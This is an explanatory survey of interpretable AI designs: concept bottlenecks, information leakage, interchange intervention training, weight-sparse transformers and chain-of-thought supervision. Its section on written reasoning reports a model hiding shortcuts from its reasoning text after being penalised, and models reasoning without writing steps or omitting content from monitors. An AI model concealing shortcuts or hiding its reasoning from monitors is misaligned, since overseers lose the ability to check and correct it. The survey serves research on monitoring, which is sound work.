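Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, modified ordinary image networks so that they had to predict named concepts before answering. They resized one layer to have a single neuron for each concept, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray, and trained each neuron to predict its concept. If x is the image, g the part that predicts the concepts, and f the part that turns them into an answer, then

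answer = f(g(x))

The image can affect the answer only through the concept scores. This isn't true of an ordinary network with an auxiliary loss for the same concepts, which may predict them correctly without using them to produce the answer.

The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches g to predict concepts from images, and f to predict answers from the true concepts.
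- Sequential training teaches g first, then teaches f from g's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both together, minimising the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Radiologists assessed ten concepts in the X-rays and graded severity from 0 to 3. The bird photographs covered 200 species and were labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Lower figures are better throughout the table. The concept errors for the ordinary network are those of linear probes.

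| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Error in X-ray concepts | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The X-rays were a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade.

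A concept bottleneck makes stage substitution possible again, since a person can replace a wrong concept score with the right one and rerun the final stage, f. Correcting two concepts lowered the error in the X-ray grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, and a working radiologist would sometimes make the wrong correction.

When joint training gave the concepts too little weight, with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, correcting the X-ray concepts to their true values made the grades slightly worse. The neurons were still named after the concepts, but f had learned to use them differently. This is direct evidence for Ought's warning, and it shows that the problem depends on how much weight training gives the concepts.

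Bottlenecks can also make a model rely less on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so the models had seen each attribute against many backgrounds. The bottleneck models' error rates were still about twice as high as on the original photographs.

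The main drawback is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a version that replaces the fixed list of concepts with a written caption. On the 20 classes the model most often got wrong, adding one suitable concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. A real user would probably benefit less, because the researchers already knew the correct class and chose the concept from it.

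Naming the concepts doesn't make f, the part of the model that turns them into a prediction, readable. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that f usually either remains a black box or becomes simpler but less accurate. They trained a tree-based model to imitate f, so that people could see which combinations of concepts mattered and which were most worth checking.

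### Information that leaks through a concept

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. One network scored each image on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer to both was always no, so the correct answers gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network given only the two scores could tell odd from even 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

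The scores varied with the digit's shape. A nine, for instance, might look slightly more like a four than a zero does. The scores carried this extra information even though nothing in training had rewarded it. The researchers had finished training the concept network before they introduced the odd-or-even task.

Joint training can make leakage much stronger. In another test, models had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had neurons for only two of them. A network with access to the true signs of those two numbers scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two neurons must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled neuron did not stop the leakage. In a separate experiment, training the concept representations to be uncorrelated did not stop it either.

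Leakage makes explanations unreliable. If a model's score for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, a doctor cannot conclude that tremors themselves predict it. Leakage is also hard to notice because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, it does not directly affect a model's performance.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple check for leakage. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so the labels contain no information about the image or the answer, and then retrain the model. If the model's answers depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, or 10% with ten classes. Any higher accuracy is a sign of leakage. In the paper's tests, an existing model that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

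*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. When the bird models had labels for only 22 attributes, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed neurons identified 73.3%. To keep this model open to correction, Espinosa Zarlenga also penalised wrong answers it gave when it received the true concepts. On average, the model shared 4.3 of its five most influential inputs for each species with the strict model, close to the 4.5 that two strict models shared.

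These results show that a leaky model can still respond properly to corrections. They are less reassuring for someone looking for faults, because the extra 26 percentage points came from unnamed neurons, and a shortcut could be among them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same 22 concepts would explain no more and would be much less accurate. That is a good reason to use the leaky model, but its list of concepts still only partly explains how it reaches an answer.

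### Interchange intervention training

A developer can specify how each intermediate result should affect the answer, as well as what the result should be. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, do this with interchange intervention training, which turns activation patching into a training method:

1. Write a program that solves the task through named intermediate results.
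2. Assign each of these results to a part of the network.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy one part's activations from one run into the other.
4. Make the same swap in the program, and train the network to give the program's answer.

Their smallest example is a network that should output 1 only if two inputs, a and b, are both 1. It has two internal units:

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

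The network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. When both inputs are 1, the total is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, so it correctly outputs 1. It is also right for the other three possible inputs. But the researchers wanted h₁ to stand for a alone and h₂ for b alone. If they copy h₁ from a run where a is 1 and b is 0 into the run where both are 1, the output should still be 1, because a is the same in both runs. Instead, h₁ falls to 0.45, the total is exactly 1, and the network outputs 0.

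The network failed six of the 32 possible swaps even though it answered every ordinary input correctly. A single training step corrected all six. Geiger and colleagues proved that if the training loss on the swaps reaches zero, the program correctly describes how the assigned parts affect the answer.

Another test of the method used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training grids left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test grids included them. An ordinary network got none of the test grids right, and neither did a network trained with an auxiliary loss for identifying each digit. Interchange intervention training reached 93.9% accuracy, and combining it with the auxiliary loss reached 96.0%.

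Much of this gain came from copying activations between positions, which gave the network practice with digits in positions where it had never seen them. Accuracy was only 0.09% when the researchers allowed swaps only within the same position. Cutting and pasting parts of the images worked almost as well as the full method, at 90.9%, without controlling any internal step. The two methods differed more clearly on a language task, where training on recombined sentences gave perfect answers but the network still matched the program poorly when the researchers swapped its activations. Interchange intervention training was nearly perfect on both measures.

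The method requires people to write the program and decide which part of the network should hold each result. The digit network did not learn well when the researchers assigned the results to late layers, so the choice matters. Even with the program, accuracy was low on commands to walk in directions that training had not covered, at 0.3% with swaps alone and 14.7% with the auxiliary loss added. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to predicting glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes.

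The original method also lets the unassigned parts of the network influence the answer. *InterpBench* (2024) adds a rule that swapping those parts must leave the output unchanged. It includes 85 small transformers that follow known programs and passed every such test. Each transformer usually took one to eight hours to train on one graphics processor. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 more programs, but in 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce what its program did. Better training settings might have fixed some of these cases, but a complete list of correct steps was evidently not enough by itself to make training succeed.

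### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can make the steps a model learns easier to read without knowing what the right steps are. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

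The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well while every other part was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few parts severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

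One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produced two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it was single or double. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text. The circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another circuit used a shortcut to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checked whether the average was high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the sparse model helped find a fault in models that were much harder to read. The researchers did not try to correct it.

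The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Even so, their diagram of the bracket circuit left out 59 minor components with more than 1,200 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers broader support, reporting that researchers could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, though one weight can still be part of several circuits.

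Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce this, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights were more capable and easier to read, but models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights were still difficult to keep readable.

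A possible compromise is to train a small sparse model as a guide to an existing ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. This approach might be practical for a narrow but important behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

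### Steps written in words

Chain of thought is the easiest way to make a language model's steps visible, because the model writes them in ordinary language. If a model writes "6 × 7 = 48" in the middle of a calculation, a person can change 48 to 42 and let the model continue. But unlike a concept bottleneck, a written step does not block other routes to the answer, so the model can still compute things internally that it never writes down.

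Supervising written steps can improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two models trained to score solutions to competition maths problems, one using feedback on each step and the other using feedback on final answers only. For each problem, another model wrote many solutions, and each scorer picked the one it rated highest. The scorer trained on steps picked solutions with correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also worked better, but did not know whether the result would hold outside maths.

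Written reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence if training penalises what it reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judged by the written reasoning alone, the penalty would have seemed much more effective than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

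The findings from OpenAI and Google are compatible because they involve different kinds of feedback. A step in a maths solution can be judged right or wrong on its own, so the main way for a model to score better is to write a correct step. But a model penalised for admitting to a shortcut can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without admitting it. Process supervision is therefore safest where people can check the step itself, and riskier where the text is their only evidence of what the model did.

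Models also need written steps less than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the difficulty of maths problems by how long they would take a student who is good at competition maths. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes without writing out its working. The best earlier model tested managed about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

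*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, this ability is largely a by-product of making models more capable, and developers may find it hard to prevent by changing only the later stages.

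Written reasoning is still useful. Very hard problems still take many written steps, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats a model's reasoning text as one of the main things for a monitor to check, along with its actions. But finding no suspicious steps in the text is weaker evidence than it was when models had to write out most of their reasoning.

### Whether readable systems can compete

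How much accuracy a readable design loses depends heavily on whether people already know good steps for the task. The X-ray models lost none when they used the radiologists' own concepts, and speech systems that passed on written phonemes did about as well on clean recordings as those that passed on unreadable vectors. The strict bird model with only 22 attributes did far worse than the leaky one. Better training methods may narrow such gaps, but they cannot add a concept that nobody thought to include, so some loss of accuracy is likely to remain on hard tasks for which experts have no agreed method.

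Stuhlmüller and Byun thought in 2022 that either approach might win. They acknowledged that structured systems in vision and language had come to perform much worse than end-to-end ones, and they expected strong pressure to tune most systems for a final score. They hoped a process-based system could resist this pressure by checking each proposed change to itself and rejecting any that would leave a part without a clear role of its own.

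A reader of Ought's post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, asked why developers under that pressure would ever add such a check, and suggested that cost might protect readable systems better. A company building a robot arm could train one network to go from camera images to movements, or connect a general vision network to a general control network through a shared description of objects. The connected version may well be cheaper, because many other products can use the same two networks. This gives developers a reason to keep the shared description readable, but not the steps inside either network.
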